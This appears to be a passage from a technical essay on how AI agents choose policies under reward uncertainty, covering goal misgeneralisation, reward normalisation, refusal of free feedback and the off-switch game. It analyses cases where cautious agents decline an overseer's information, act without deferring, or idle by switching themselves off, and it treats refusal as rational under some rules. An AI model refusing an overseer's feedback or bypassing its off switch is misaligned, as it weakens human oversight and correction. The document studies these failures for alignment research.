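*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses regret to choose training situations. The aim is to prevent *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The paper's example is a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner.

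Here the reward function is known, and the worst case is taken over mazes rather than reward hypotheses. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, and training finds a policy within 0.01 of the best average reward. That policy can be one that always goes to the corner, which loses at most 0.01 on average but may fail in every maze where the cheese is elsewhere. If training instead brings the largest regret within 0.01 of its minimum, the policy is within 0.01 of optimal for any mix of mazes. The proof assumes that the mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy could be optimal in every maze. The minimum is therefore zero, and regret is at most 0.01 in each maze.

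Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training on random mazes with two methods that estimate regret and train more on the mazes where it is high. One method can only replay earlier mazes, while the other can also edit them. The comparison used three environments. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, a mouse used keys to open chests. Most training mazes there had few keys and many chests, while the test mazes had the reverse.

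Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the unusual mazes made up about 10% of the total in the corner and chest environments, and about 1% in the dish environment. In the corner environment, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The editing method succeeded in every environment at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%, but only when the experimenters gave it the exact best score for each maze. When it had to estimate that score from its own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest environment, because the agent rarely scored well by chance in the unusual mazes and the method therefore underestimated the best possible score.

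Maxmin can fail at this task for the same reason it fails when everything is bad under one hypothesis. If some mazes are unsolvable, the worst-case reward is zero whatever the mouse does, so the mouse has no incentive to improve in the solvable ones. Minimax regret ignores unsolvable mazes, but training can still stall. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) observe that some regret may be impossible to remove, for instance when the agent can't see everything it needs. The adversary then keeps choosing those situations, and the agent stops learning in others where it could still improve. The paper refines the objective so that the agent keeps improving in these other situations without raising its largest regret.

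This training also needs a correct reward in the unusual situations. If Alice's reward function ignored lava, a search for high-regret maps would not protect the robot, because driving through lava would cause no regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest treating the goal as uncertain in rare situations, which would require regret over reward hypotheses as well as mazes.

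## Putting reward hypotheses on a common scale

Nearly every rule for choosing a policy under reward uncertainty compares numbers from different columns of the running example, so it assumes that a point is worth the same in every column. Economists face this problem when comparing different people's utilities, as do moral philosophers when comparing the stakes under different moral theories.

We can see how much the assumption matters by changing the numbers in the r3 column in ways that preserve how r3 ranks policies and gambles between them.

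| Change to r3 | New column (bold, moderate, nothing) | Rule | Choice before | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 | −10, 6, 10 | Wald's maxmin | Nothing | Moderate |
| Divide by 10 | −2, −0.4, 0 | Minimax regret | Moderate | Bold |
| Multiply by 10 | −200, −40, 0 | Expected reward | Bold | Moderate |

Adding 10 to r3 makes the lowest values −10, 3 and 0. Dividing r3 by 10 makes the largest regrets 2, 4 and 10. Multiplying r3 by 10 makes the expected values −12.8, 0.5 and 0. Each of these changes alters what the agent does, even though an overseer who always chose perfectly would act the same way under any version of r3.

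| Rule | Add a constant to one hypothesis | Multiply one hypothesis by a positive number |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | no effect | no effect |
| Best policy for the most probable hypothesis | no effect | no effect |
| Expected reward | no effect | can change the choice |
| Minimax regret | no effect | can change the choice |
| Maxmin, over hypotheses or distributions | can change the choice | can change the choice |
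| Hurwicz and alpha-maxmin | can change the choice | can change the choice |
| CVaR with q below 1 | can change the choice | can change the choice |
| Smooth and entropic rules | can change the choice | can change the choice |

Adding a constant to one hypothesis does not affect choices under expected reward, because it raises every policy's score by the same amount, or under regret, because it cancels within the column. Under the entropic rule, adding k to one hypothesis has the same effect on choices as multiplying that hypothesis's probability by exp(−k/θ) and renormalising. At θ = 10, adding 10 to r3 is equivalent to cutting its probability from 0.1 to about 0.04.

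The two rules that neither change affects aren't much use here. Dominance can't rank the three policies, and the agent that plans for the most probable hypothesis ignores r3 and takes the bold policy.

### What the data fix

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what each kind of evidence would leave undetermined about the reward function if the agent had an unlimited amount of it. Its theorems imply the following for the total reward of a complete run.

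| Evidence | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Error-free rankings of runs | a constant and a positive multiple, and sometimes more |
| Choices between lotteries over runs | a constant and a positive multiple |
| Softmax comparisons of runs, with known noise | a constant |
| Softmax comparisons of fragments of runs, with known noise | nothing |

An overseer who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the size of differences in reward than one who never does. Under the softmax model, the overseer errs less often when the difference in reward is larger, so the error rate measures the difference. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. It also depends on knowing how noisy the overseer is, since a careless overseer with strong preferences can give the same answers as a careful one with weak preferences. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*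 (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model sets the noise scale to one by assumption, which makes the labeller's unreliability the unit of reward.

A reward model trained on labellers' preferences values a correction by how consistently they prefer it, which is a strange way to measure harm. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Labellers would prefer the corrected version nearly every time in both cases, so the model assigns the two corrections about the same value.

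### Utility that depends on the state

The classical theorems assume a common scale, so they don't supply one either. In Savage's theory and in Gilboa and Schmeidler's, an outcome has the same utility in every state of the world. A prize of $100 is worth the same whether the ball is red or black. In reward learning, the state is the utility function itself, so the utility of an outcome can change with the state. Driving across the strip of unfamiliar ground is worth 10 if r1 is true and −20 if r3 is true. One can make utility independent of the state again by treating "10 points" as the outcome, but that assumes a common scale.

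Economists study this under the name *state-dependent utility*. Suppose an agent maximises Σ p_i v_i. If we multiply the values under each hypothesis i by any positive number k_i, divide that hypothesis's probability by k_i, and rescale the probabilities to sum to one, every policy's score changes by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. In the running example, an expected-reward agent ranks the policies identically whether r3 has probability 0.1 and values of −20, −4 and 0, or probability 0.011 and values of −200, −40 and 0 (with r1 and r2 rescaled to 0.659 and 0.330).

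Choices between acts can't reveal beliefs without further information. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives the example of a woman who believes that her sick husband has a 10% chance of recovering. If money is worth twice as much to her if he recovers, she will bet as though the chance were about 18%, and an observer who assumes that money is always worth the same to her will mistake that figure for her belief. An earlier version of the paper, *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), shows that, with two states, any probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits the same choices, given suitable utilities.

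A reward-learning agent still has this problem, even though it gets its probabilities from Bayes' rule and not from its own choices, because a designer has to give each hypothesis a prior probability and a scale. Only the product of the two matters for expected reward, so an argument about whether r3 deserves a probability of 0.1 is incomplete until somebody says how large a point is under r3.

Under the cautious rules, the trade-off isn't exact. At q = 0.2, a CVaR agent with the original numbers does nothing. With the second description, the moderate policy's CVaR rises from −0.5 to about 0.64, and the agent chooses it. The choice changes because CVaR caps the probability of each hypothesis, so a rare catastrophe and a likelier, milder one no longer count the same.

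### Choosing the zero point

One remedy is to score each policy by its gain over a reference policy. This removes the arbitrary constant under each hypothesis, but not the arbitrary scale factor.

With Wald's rule, the reference policy matters more than anything else. If doing nothing is the reference, the agent does nothing. If the moderate policy is the reference, the bold policy's gains are 4, 1 and −16, those of doing nothing are −6, −3 and 4, and the agent takes the moderate policy. If the bold policy is the reference, the agent takes the bold policy. This happens because the reference always scores exactly zero, and another policy can score higher only by beating it under every hypothesis. So when nothing does that, Wald's rule simply returns whatever the designer chose as the reference. (At least this choice doesn't depend on the scale of any column, since multiplying a loss by a positive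 number leaves it a loss.)

A designer can also set the zero point by accident when choosing how the robot's features encode the terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that their posterior doesn't change if a constant is added to every feature in the training environment. Suppose a robot has never encountered lava and considers two weights for the lava feature, −5 and +5. If the feature is 1 on lava and 0 elsewhere, then on a one-step route, avoiding lava is worth 0 under both weights and crossing it is worth −5 in the worst case, so a maxmin robot avoids it. If an engineer instead encodes the same information as 0 on lava and −1 elsewhere, crossing is worth 0 under both weights and avoiding is worth −5 in the worst case, so the robot crosses the lava.

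This may help explain why the average features from training were the best reference point in their experiments. There was no lava in training, so subtracting the training average puts the zero at "no lava" under either encoding.

The baseline regret of Brown and colleagues uses the demonstrator as the reference. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), which extends their method to larger problems, notes that this makes it riskier to enter areas the demonstrator didn't visit. If rewards are a weighted sum of features, whatever the agent and the demonstrator have in common cancels out, so only the differences carry risk. In the running example, if the demonstrator followed the moderate policy, a CVaR agent would copy the demonstrator for q below 0.725 and take the bold policy above that. It would never choose to do nothing, whereas without the demonstrator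 it did so for q below about 0.233.

This seems reasonable when the demonstrator is competent. A bad demonstrator provides a bad default, and a more cautious agent sticks to that default more closely.

### Equal range and equal variance

The size of a point is also arbitrary. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) study ways to set it for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each method makes some statistic the same for every theory. *Range normalisation* gives every theory the same difference in value between its best and worst options, and *variance normalisation* gives every theory the same variance in value across options.

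Here is the running example under both normalizations. Range normalization gives the worst policy under each hypothesis a 0 and the best a 1. Variance normalization gives each hypothesis a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the three policies, weighted equally.

| Score | Bold | Moderate | Nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range, expected value | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.10 | Bold |
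| Equal range, lowest value | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | Moderate |
| Equal variance, expected value | 0.84 | 0.26 | −1.10 | Bold |
| Equal variance, lowest value | −1.39 | 0.16 | −1.37 | Moderate |

Wald's rule no longer selects doing nothing. With equal ranges it also matches minimax regret, because each hypothesis's best policy is worth 1, so regret is 1 minus value.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the methods by the principle of *equal say*, which holds that equally probable theories should have equal influence on decisions. They picture a theory as a point whose coordinates are the values it assigns to the options. A theory that values all options equally has no influence, so they measure a theory's say by its distance from the nearest such theory. Equal say then means equal variance if distance is measured in a straight line, and equal range if it is measured by the largest coordinate difference.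 A second argument, based on how much a theory would gain from a vote, supports variance but not range, so they tentatively prefer variance.

They also give a counterexample to range normalisation. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. With equal ranges, one lie is as bad on the second theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first, so she mustn't lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. Range normalisation gives too much influence to theories that sort options into "forbidden" and "fine". For example, suppose there are 100 options. One theory values half of them at 1 and half at 0. Another values one option at 1, one at −1 and the rest at 0. Equalising variance instead gives the second theory a range about seven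 times that of the first.

Normalising within a single decision discards the size of the stakes, which is a serious difficulty for reward learning. If r3 valued the bold and moderate policies at −200 and −40, and r1 and r2 stayed as they are, the table above wouldn't change, and an agent that maximised the expected normalised reward would still drive over the lava. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such methods *narrow* and prefer *broad* ones, which equalise the average range or variance over all the decisions the agent might face. Suppose 99% of decisions are on familiar ground, where r1 and r3 both have a range of 10, and r2 has a range of 4 everywhere. With the original values on the strip, r3's average range is 10.1, and the agent takes the bold policy, which scores 0.70 against 0.55 for the moderate one. With −200 and −40, r3's average range is 11.9, the bold policy scores about −0.78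 and the moderate one 0.25, so the agent takes the moderate policy.

Narrow methods also lead to cyclic preferences. When only two options are available, range and variance normalisation both give each hypothesis a vote in proportion to its probability. If three equally probable hypotheses rank three policies as ABC, BCA and CAB, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one.

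Broad methods need a list of possible decisions and a probability for each. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take these from the agent's initial beliefs so that the scale doesn't change as the agent learns, but they admit that people would often struggle to apply the method. It should be easier for a robot designer, who could use a set of test environments as the list but would still have to decide how often lava appears in them.

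The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which describes joint work with the same three philosophers, also considers *collective* normalisations, where one function's scale may depend on the others. One example is Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the gains over a default. Multiplying one column by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so it doesn't change the choice. In the running example, the solution gives no useful guidance if the default is to do nothing, because no policy gains under r3. According to the post, a normalisation that respects unanimous preferences can neither ignore irrelevant options nor resist lying unless it lets a single utility function decide everything.

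Giving every hypothesis equal influence is less appealing for reward hypotheses than for moral theories. More is at stake under some reward hypotheses than under others, and erasing that difference removes information that a cautious agent needs. Moral theories may have no common scale, but the reward hypotheses all describe the same overseer, who can often say how bad one thing would be compared with another.

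The hypotheses may also agree about part of the world. Earlier we supposed that r1 and r3 assign the same rewards wherever the overseer has driven. Two familiar outcomes with different values then fix both the zero and the unit for those two hypotheses, so the −20 has a meaning on their common scale. The choice of where to assume agreement can determine which hypothesis dominates. In an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, average utilitarianism values the average of people's wellbeing and total utilitarianism values the sum. Total utilitarianism dominates nearly every real decision if we assume the two agree about worlds with one person, and average utilitarianism does if we assume they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people.

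### How current work handles learned rewards

Some recent papers use measures designed to ignore scale when comparing learned rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) builds on EPIC, a distance that removes potential shaping and then measures correlation, so adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the result. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) also ignores shaping and positive rescaling. These measures are useful for checking whether two reward functions favour the same behaviour, but they can't show whether it's safe to average those functions with others. For example, the distance between r3 and ten times r3 is zero, yet replacing one with the other changed the expected-reward agent's choice.

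Work on language models mostly uses narrow normalisation. *DARC* (2026) subtracts each reward model's mean score for a prompt and divides by its standard deviation before combining the models. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) standardises Bradley–Terry scores within groups of attempts at the same task, on the grounds that the scores share no scale across tasks. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) uses range normalisation to compare training runs with different reward systems, and also reports accuracy as a common measure. Standardising is harmless for ranking candidates under a single reward model, but when several models disagree, it gives a model that scores two answers almost equally the same influence as one that scores one of them as disastrous.

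*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) instead uses separate calibration data to put its judges' scores on a common scale. It points out that converting scores to ranks doesn't justify adding them, and that if the intervals between a judge's raw scores aren't meaningful, the conversion to the common scale has to be learned against a target shared by all the judges. This takes more work, but it preserves differences in stakes if the target measures them.

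### Asking how much it matters

The most direct remedy is to ask the overseer about strength of preference. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only data on which of two responses is better can always select the best language model, because the data don't show whether an improvement on one prompt outweighs a decline on another. Such trade-offs occur in practice. In one run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method, the loss on 27 of 100 validation prompts was worse at the end than at the start.

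One study asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five labellers did this for over 25,000 pairs and reported that it took roughly 6–10% longer than just picking the better response. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. Part of that gap may reflect a mismatch of units, since the choices don't show how many dollars a unit of reward is worth. The distribution of amounts had a sharper peak and thinner tails than Bradley–Terry implies.

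Money works as a scale only if an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person. Here the labellers stated amounts without paying them, and people differ in how freely they spend imaginary money, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's answers by that labeller's standard deviation. This is the same variance normalisation, applied to people, and it would shrink the answers of someone who had seen unusually serious errors.

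*ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times instead of numerical ratings to order comparisons by strength of preference. Under further assumptions about how these strengths combine, the ordering determines a scale with meaningful differences. But response time also depends on how long or confusing the compared responses are, so the method needs comparisons that are similar in those respects.

Alice's robot could measure the strength of her preference by asking how much she would pay to keep it off the strip. If each hypothesis implies an amount, r1 and r3 share a unit, and her answer would probably also show which of them is wrong.

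## Updating, asking the overseer and accepting shutdown

Asking Alice what she would pay to keep the robot off the strip helps only if the robot chooses to hear the answer and then acts on it. An agent that maximises expected reward normally does both. A cautious agent may abandon a plan it preferred earlier, give up reward to avoid information it could have had at no loss, or stay idle because asking would slightly reduce its reward.

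### Updating a set one distribution at a time

An agent with a single posterior updates it by Bayes' rule. An agent with a set C of distributions can update each one this way and keep all the results, which economists call *prior-by-prior updating*. A maxmin agent then applies its rule to the updated set.

Ellsberg's urn shows how this can make an agent abandon its plan. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Suppose every winning bet pays 10. A bet on black or yellow wins with probability 2/3, so it is worth 6.67. A bet on red or yellow may win with probability as low as 1/3, so its worst case is 3.33. The agent bets on black or yellow. Somebody then draws a ball, announces that it isn't yellow, and lets the agent switch bets. The probability that the ball is red is now between 1/3 (if the urn has no yellow balls) and 1 (if it has no black ones).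 Red is therefore worth at least 3.33, while black may be worth nothing, so the agent switches.

If the ball had been yellow, both bets would have won. So no announcement could have made the agent prefer its original bet, even though it preferred that bet beforehand. Yellow was valuable at the start as a hedge, because fewer black balls mean more yellow ones, but the hedge is useless once the agent knows the ball isn't yellow.

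An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it remains willing to carry out the plan that looked best at the start. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, used failures of dynamic consistency to attack ambiguity models in general. An earlier version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), shows that the consequences depend on whether the agent foresees that it will switch bets. A *naive* agent, which doesn't foresee this, will pay a small fee to reach a position where it can bet on black or yellow. When it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it switches and ends up with the bet on red or yellow, which it could have had without paying the fee. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the switch and prefers not to hear whether the ball is yellow.

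### Refusing free feedback

The same thing can happen with feedback from an overseer. Suppose an action is equally likely to be good, earning 10, or bad, earning −4. Acting is then worth 3 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Before choosing, the agent can listen to a free message that says "good" or "bad". The agent knows only that the message is right with a probability between z and 1.

After "good", the action is good with probability at least z, so acting is worth at least 14z − 4. A maxmin agent that updates prior by prior therefore acts if z is at least 2/7. After "bad", the agent does nothing, because the message might be perfectly accurate and acting would then earn −4. So if the agent listens, it will act only after "good". With accuracy a, this plan earns 10 with probability a/2 and −4 with probability (1 − a)/2, which averages 7a − 2, or 7z − 2 in the worst case.

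| z | Act without listening | Listen first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.8 | Refuse |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2.2 | Refuse |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3.6 | Listen |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | Listen |

The agent refuses unless z exceeds 5/7 (about 0.71). At z = 0.6, it would give up as much as 0.8 to avoid a message it knows is right more often than not.

The reason is that the agent's pessimistic assumption changes with the message. It assumes an accuracy of 0.6 after "good" and 1 after "bad". An imagined adversary who had to choose one accuracy before the message arrived couldn't choose both values.

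When z is below one half, the message also makes the agent's probabilities vaguer. At z = 0.4, the probability that the action is good goes from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.4 to 1 after "good", or 0 to 0.6 after "bad". Whichever message the agent hears, its range of probabilities widens around the old value, which statisticians call *dilation*. The agent can refuse without dilation, though. At z = 0.6 it still refuses, even though the two ranges are 0.6 to 1 and 0 to 0.4, and neither contains 0.5.

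An expected-utility agent that updates correctly never expects to lose by listening. If it takes the accuracy to be 0.6, it acts whichever message arrives and still expects to earn 3. If it takes the accuracy to be 0.8, it acts only on "good" and expects to earn 3.6. The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. After any message, the agent can still do what it would have done without it, so its best choice can't be worse in expectation.

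The "updates correctly" condition is not trivial. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that the agent must be certain that it will follow Bayes' rule, and that exact updating is computationally intractable in general. Suppose an agent knows that the accuracy is 0.6 but knows that it will treat any message as infallible. Listening is then worth 2.2, and the agent is right to refuse to listen.

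A CVaR agent can refuse even an answer that is certain to be true. In the running example at q = 0.4, it takes the moderate policy, which scores 1.25. Suppose the overseer offers to say whether r1 is the right reward function. If yes, the bold policy earns 10. If no, r2 and r3 remain, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The agent would like to take the moderate policy in that case, which would keep its overall score at 1.25. But once it hears "no", it evaluates the policy on the worst 0.4 of its new posterior, with 0.25 from r3 and 0.15 from r2. The moderate policy now scores (0.25 × −4 + 0.15 × 3)/0.4 = −1.375, so the agent does nothing.

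An agent that foresees this values the overseer's offer at 0, because it would receive no reward in the worst 40% of cases. It prefers not to hear the answer, although the answer would raise its expected reward from 4.1 to 6.

Smooth and entropic rules avoid this problem when the answer depends only on which hypothesis is true. Their score is built from a sum over hypotheses, so the best plan for one answer doesn't depend on the plan for another. The problem can return if the answer is noisy, because V averages over the noise before the concave function φ is applied.

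### Is refusing information irrational?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein call a choice rational if the person who made it wouldn't want to revise it after seeing it analysed. They think refusing information fails this test. A statistician who chose to ignore data ought to be embarrassed, and information should, if anything, be worth more to somebody who lacks reliable odds.

They also argue that forcing the agent to keep its plan replaces one oddity with another, because its bets then depend on sunk costs, which economics students are taught to ignore. Suppose an agent can pay 3 to make a yellow ball pay 10 instead of nothing. It then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on red or black. Paying and then betting on black is worth 6.67 − 3 = 3.67, compared with 3.33 for not paying and betting on red. So the agent pays and, if it keeps to its plan, later bets on black. If the fee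 were 4, it wouldn't pay and would bet on red. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the two situations differ only in money it can't get back, yet it bets on different colours.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that Ellsberg's choices come from a habit of distrusting bets. The habit is useful in everyday life, because a person who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can influence them, but it doesn't help in an experiment with an urn that nobody has rigged.

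Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, accepts the test but disagrees with the conclusion drawn from it. The sure-thing principle gives expected-utility agents both dynamic consistency and *consequentialism* (their choices depend only on what can still happen). A theory that allows every kind of attitude to ambiguity can keep only one of these properties. In his view, a person who has thought this through and still refuses the information has no reason to be embarrassed, and critics who disagree are expressing their own tastes.

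Siniscalchi's more useful point is that an agent who refuses information is also refusing to pass the decision to a later self with different preferences. If the agent can bind itself to any plan in advance, information can't hurt it, because one available plan is to ignore what it hears. Siniscalchi illustrates this with a version of the urn in which information has value. Without the announcement, the agent can bet on red or yellow, with a worst case of 3.33, or on black alone, with a worst case of 0. With the announcement and a binding plan, it can bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on black otherwise, which is worth 6.67. Without a binding plan, it would switch from black to red and be back at 3.33, so the loss of commitment exactly cancels the value of the information.

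Al-Najjar and Weinstein also disagree with Siniscalchi about whether it makes sense for an agent facing uncertainty to want to restrict its own later choices. They accept that it makes sense for smokers to flush away their cigarettes, since nobody can reason a craving away, but they say that an agent constructs its own model of uncertainty and can change it. Siniscalchi replies that anyone who dislikes the choices their model implies is free to drop it, and that the question of commitment arises only for people who have reflected on their preferences and kept them.

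We can set aside much of this dispute for a machine, because an overseer can reject a system that turns down feedback whether or not the system is irrational. Siniscalchi's diagnosis suggests letting the agent bind itself, but that doesn't give the overseer everything they might want. In the feedback example at z = 0.6, an agent that can bind itself will listen to the feedback but act even if it hears "bad", because acting whichever message it hears guarantees 3, while following the message guarantees only 2.2.

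### Four ways to keep a plan

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, keep prior-by-prior updating and restrict the set of distributions. They prove that an agent that follows maxmin at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if it updates prior by prior and its set is *rectangular*. A set is rectangular if we can take the probabilities of the next message from one distribution in the set, and the probabilities after each message from any others, and the combination is always in the set too. The adversary can therefore choose again after every message, just as it could choose separately in each situation with the rectangular sets of reward functions described earlier.

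Any set has a smallest rectangular enlargement. In the feedback example at z = 0.6, this enlargement lets the accuracy of "good" differ from the accuracy of "bad", so the probability that the action is good, before any message, runs from 0.3 to 0.7. If the agent uses this set whether or not it listens, acting without listening is worth only 0.2 and listening is worth 2.2. The agent therefore listens, but only because it no longer believes that the odds are even.

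Al-Najjar and Weinstein make a similar complaint about the urn. The trouble arises when the agent learns whether the ball is yellow, though not when it learns whether the ball is red. A rectangular set for the yellow case has to include a distribution that gives red a probability of 1/9, even though everyone knows that a third of the balls are red. The enlarged set reverses Ellsberg's preference, because the worst case of a bet on black or yellow falls to 0. They say that a theory of rational choice shouldn't work only for convenient kinds of information.

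Epstein and Schneider's approach suits designers who can specify the agent's uncertainty one step at a time, since the agent can then plan by working backwards from the end. It suits reward uncertainty less well, because the overseer has a single objective, but a rectangular set lets the adversary switch objectives after each message.

The counterpart for tail risk is nested CVaR, the step-by-step version described earlier. In the example with the truthful answer about r1, an agent that uses nested CVaR plans from the outset to do nothing after "no", and it keeps to that plan. However, this makes the agent more cautious. At q = 0.4, the adversary can multiply a probability by up to 2.5 at each stage, so over two stages it can raise the probability of r3 from 0.1 to 0.625. With many stages, the agent approaches Wald's rule. It may also still prefer not to ask, because asking creates the extra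 stage.

The CVaR agent can instead adjust q as it learns. The answer "no" had a probability of 0.4, so the adversary used its whole factor of 2.5 to make that answer certain. To stay consistent with its first plan, the agent should then average over r2 and r3 with no further caution. This gives the moderate policy a value of 1.25, which is still better than doing nothing. In general, though, the right q after one answer depends on what the agent planned to do after the other answers.

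*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) applies the same idea to maxmin. The agent keeps its first plan and applies Bayes' rule to only some of its distributions, and which ones it updates depends on the plan. In the sunk-cost example, an agent that has paid 3 discards every distribution that gives black a probability below 1/6. After the announcement, its probability for black ranges from 1/3 to 2/3. An agent that hasn't paid discards nothing, so its range is 0 to 2/3. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts. Siniscalchi replies that dependence on the plan is the whole purpose of the method, though he shares some of their misgivings. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to smooth, variational and regret-based rules.

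*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, also keeps the plan but doesn't discard any distributions. Kosoy and Appel designed it for an agent whose environment is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe in full. Each hypothesis is therefore a set of distributions, and the agent follows maxmin. When the agent learns something, each distribution keeps its weights on what is still possible and gains a constant equal to the reward that the agent's policy would have earned under that distribution in the cases that didn't occur.

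We can check this on the feedback example at z = 0.6. Suppose the agent's policy is to act if it hears "good", and it has just heard "bad". For accuracy a, the remaining weights are (1 − a)/2 on a good action and a/2 on a bad one, so acting adds 5 − 7a. The other message adds a constant 7a − 2. Acting totals 3 for every accuracy, while doing nothing totals 7a − 2, which could be as low as 2.2. The agent therefore acts, as it would have chosen to in advance. The full rule also rescales these totals, which doesn't affect the choice. In Siniscalchi's terms, Kosoy and Appel give up consequentialism, since rewards that are no longer possible affect what the agent does.

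### The off-switch game

In the feedback example, the agent decides what to do with the message, whereas an off switch gives the overseer the final decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to maximise the overseer's utility but doesn't know how much utility, U, an action would bring. The robot can act at once and get U, switch itself off and get 0, or defer by proposing the action and leaving its off switch working. If it defers, it gets U when the overseer allows the action and 0 otherwise.

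In Stuart Russell's version, a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The robot thinks U is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the robot defers, Alice allows the booking with probability 0.6. The bookings she allows are worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 18 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for an overseer who never makes a mistake. In the hotel case, deferring beats acting by 0.4 × 20 = 8, because it avoids the losses when U is negative. It beats switching off by 0.6 × 30 = 18, because it keeps the gains when U is positive. The robot's incentive to defer is the smaller of these two differences. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The result depends on the overseer's choice being connected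 to U. If the switch went off at random, deferring could never beat the better of the other two options.

The incentive also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If U lies between −10 and 90, acting is worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5, so the robot will act alone if asking reduces utility by more than 0.5.

Part of this result holds without expected utility. If the overseer makes no errors, deferring earns the larger of U and 0. Whatever U is, that is at least as good as acting or switching off, so every monotone rule ranks deferring at least as high as both. The cautious rules, however, produce ties. The table gives the scores in the hotel case and the highest cost at which the robot would still ask.

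| Rule | Act | Switch off | Defer | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| Wald's maxmin | −40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, q = 0.2 | −30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, q = 0.6 | −10 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Entropic, θ = 10 | −17.0 | 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

Alice rejects the booking in the worst 40% of cases, where deferring earns 0, the same as switching off. A CVaR agent with q up to 0.4 considers only these cases, so it is indifferent between the two, and if asking reduces its payoff at all, it switches itself off. For larger q, deferring scores 50(q − 0.4)²/q, which rises slowly at first and is only 1 at q = 0.5.

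This idleness is another case in which Wald's rule selects the reference policy, since U measures the gain over switching off. An agent that minimises its maximum regret instead asks whenever asking loses less than 40 in utility, or less than 24 if it can randomise between acting and switching off. Acting has a maximum regret of 40 and switching off one of 60, while the regret of deferring is just the utility lost by asking.

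The ties arguably do not make the robot less safe, because a maxmin robot never disables its switch. But they make the robot useless, and a developer whose robot never does anything will be tempted to make it less cautious.

### When the overseer makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the child's choice is weak evidence of whether the drive is going well. They model a fallible adult by the softmax rule, under which she allows an action worth U to her with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/b)), where b measures carelessness. With b = 10, Alice would wrongly allow a booking worth −40 about 1.8% of the time and one worth −5 about 38% of the time.

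Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any pattern of mistakes. Their analysis needs only the probability that U is positive, its average when positive and when negative, and the overseer's chance of choosing correctly in each case. If Alice is right with probability a in both cases, deferring in the hotel example is worth

0.6 × 30 × a − 0.4 × 20 × (1 − a) = 26a − 8

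This exceeds the 10 from acting only if a is above 9/13, or about 0.69. If the robot knows only that a lies between z and 1 and plans for the lowest accuracy, it defers only if z exceeds 0.69. The feedback example has the same structure with different numbers.

Under Wald's rule, any chance that Alice makes a mistake breaks the tie in favour of switching off. If she errs 1% of the time, deferring has a worst case of −0.4. If she errs as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, with b = 10, the worst case is about −2.8, which occurs when the booking is worth about −13, a substantial loss that she doesn't reliably notice.

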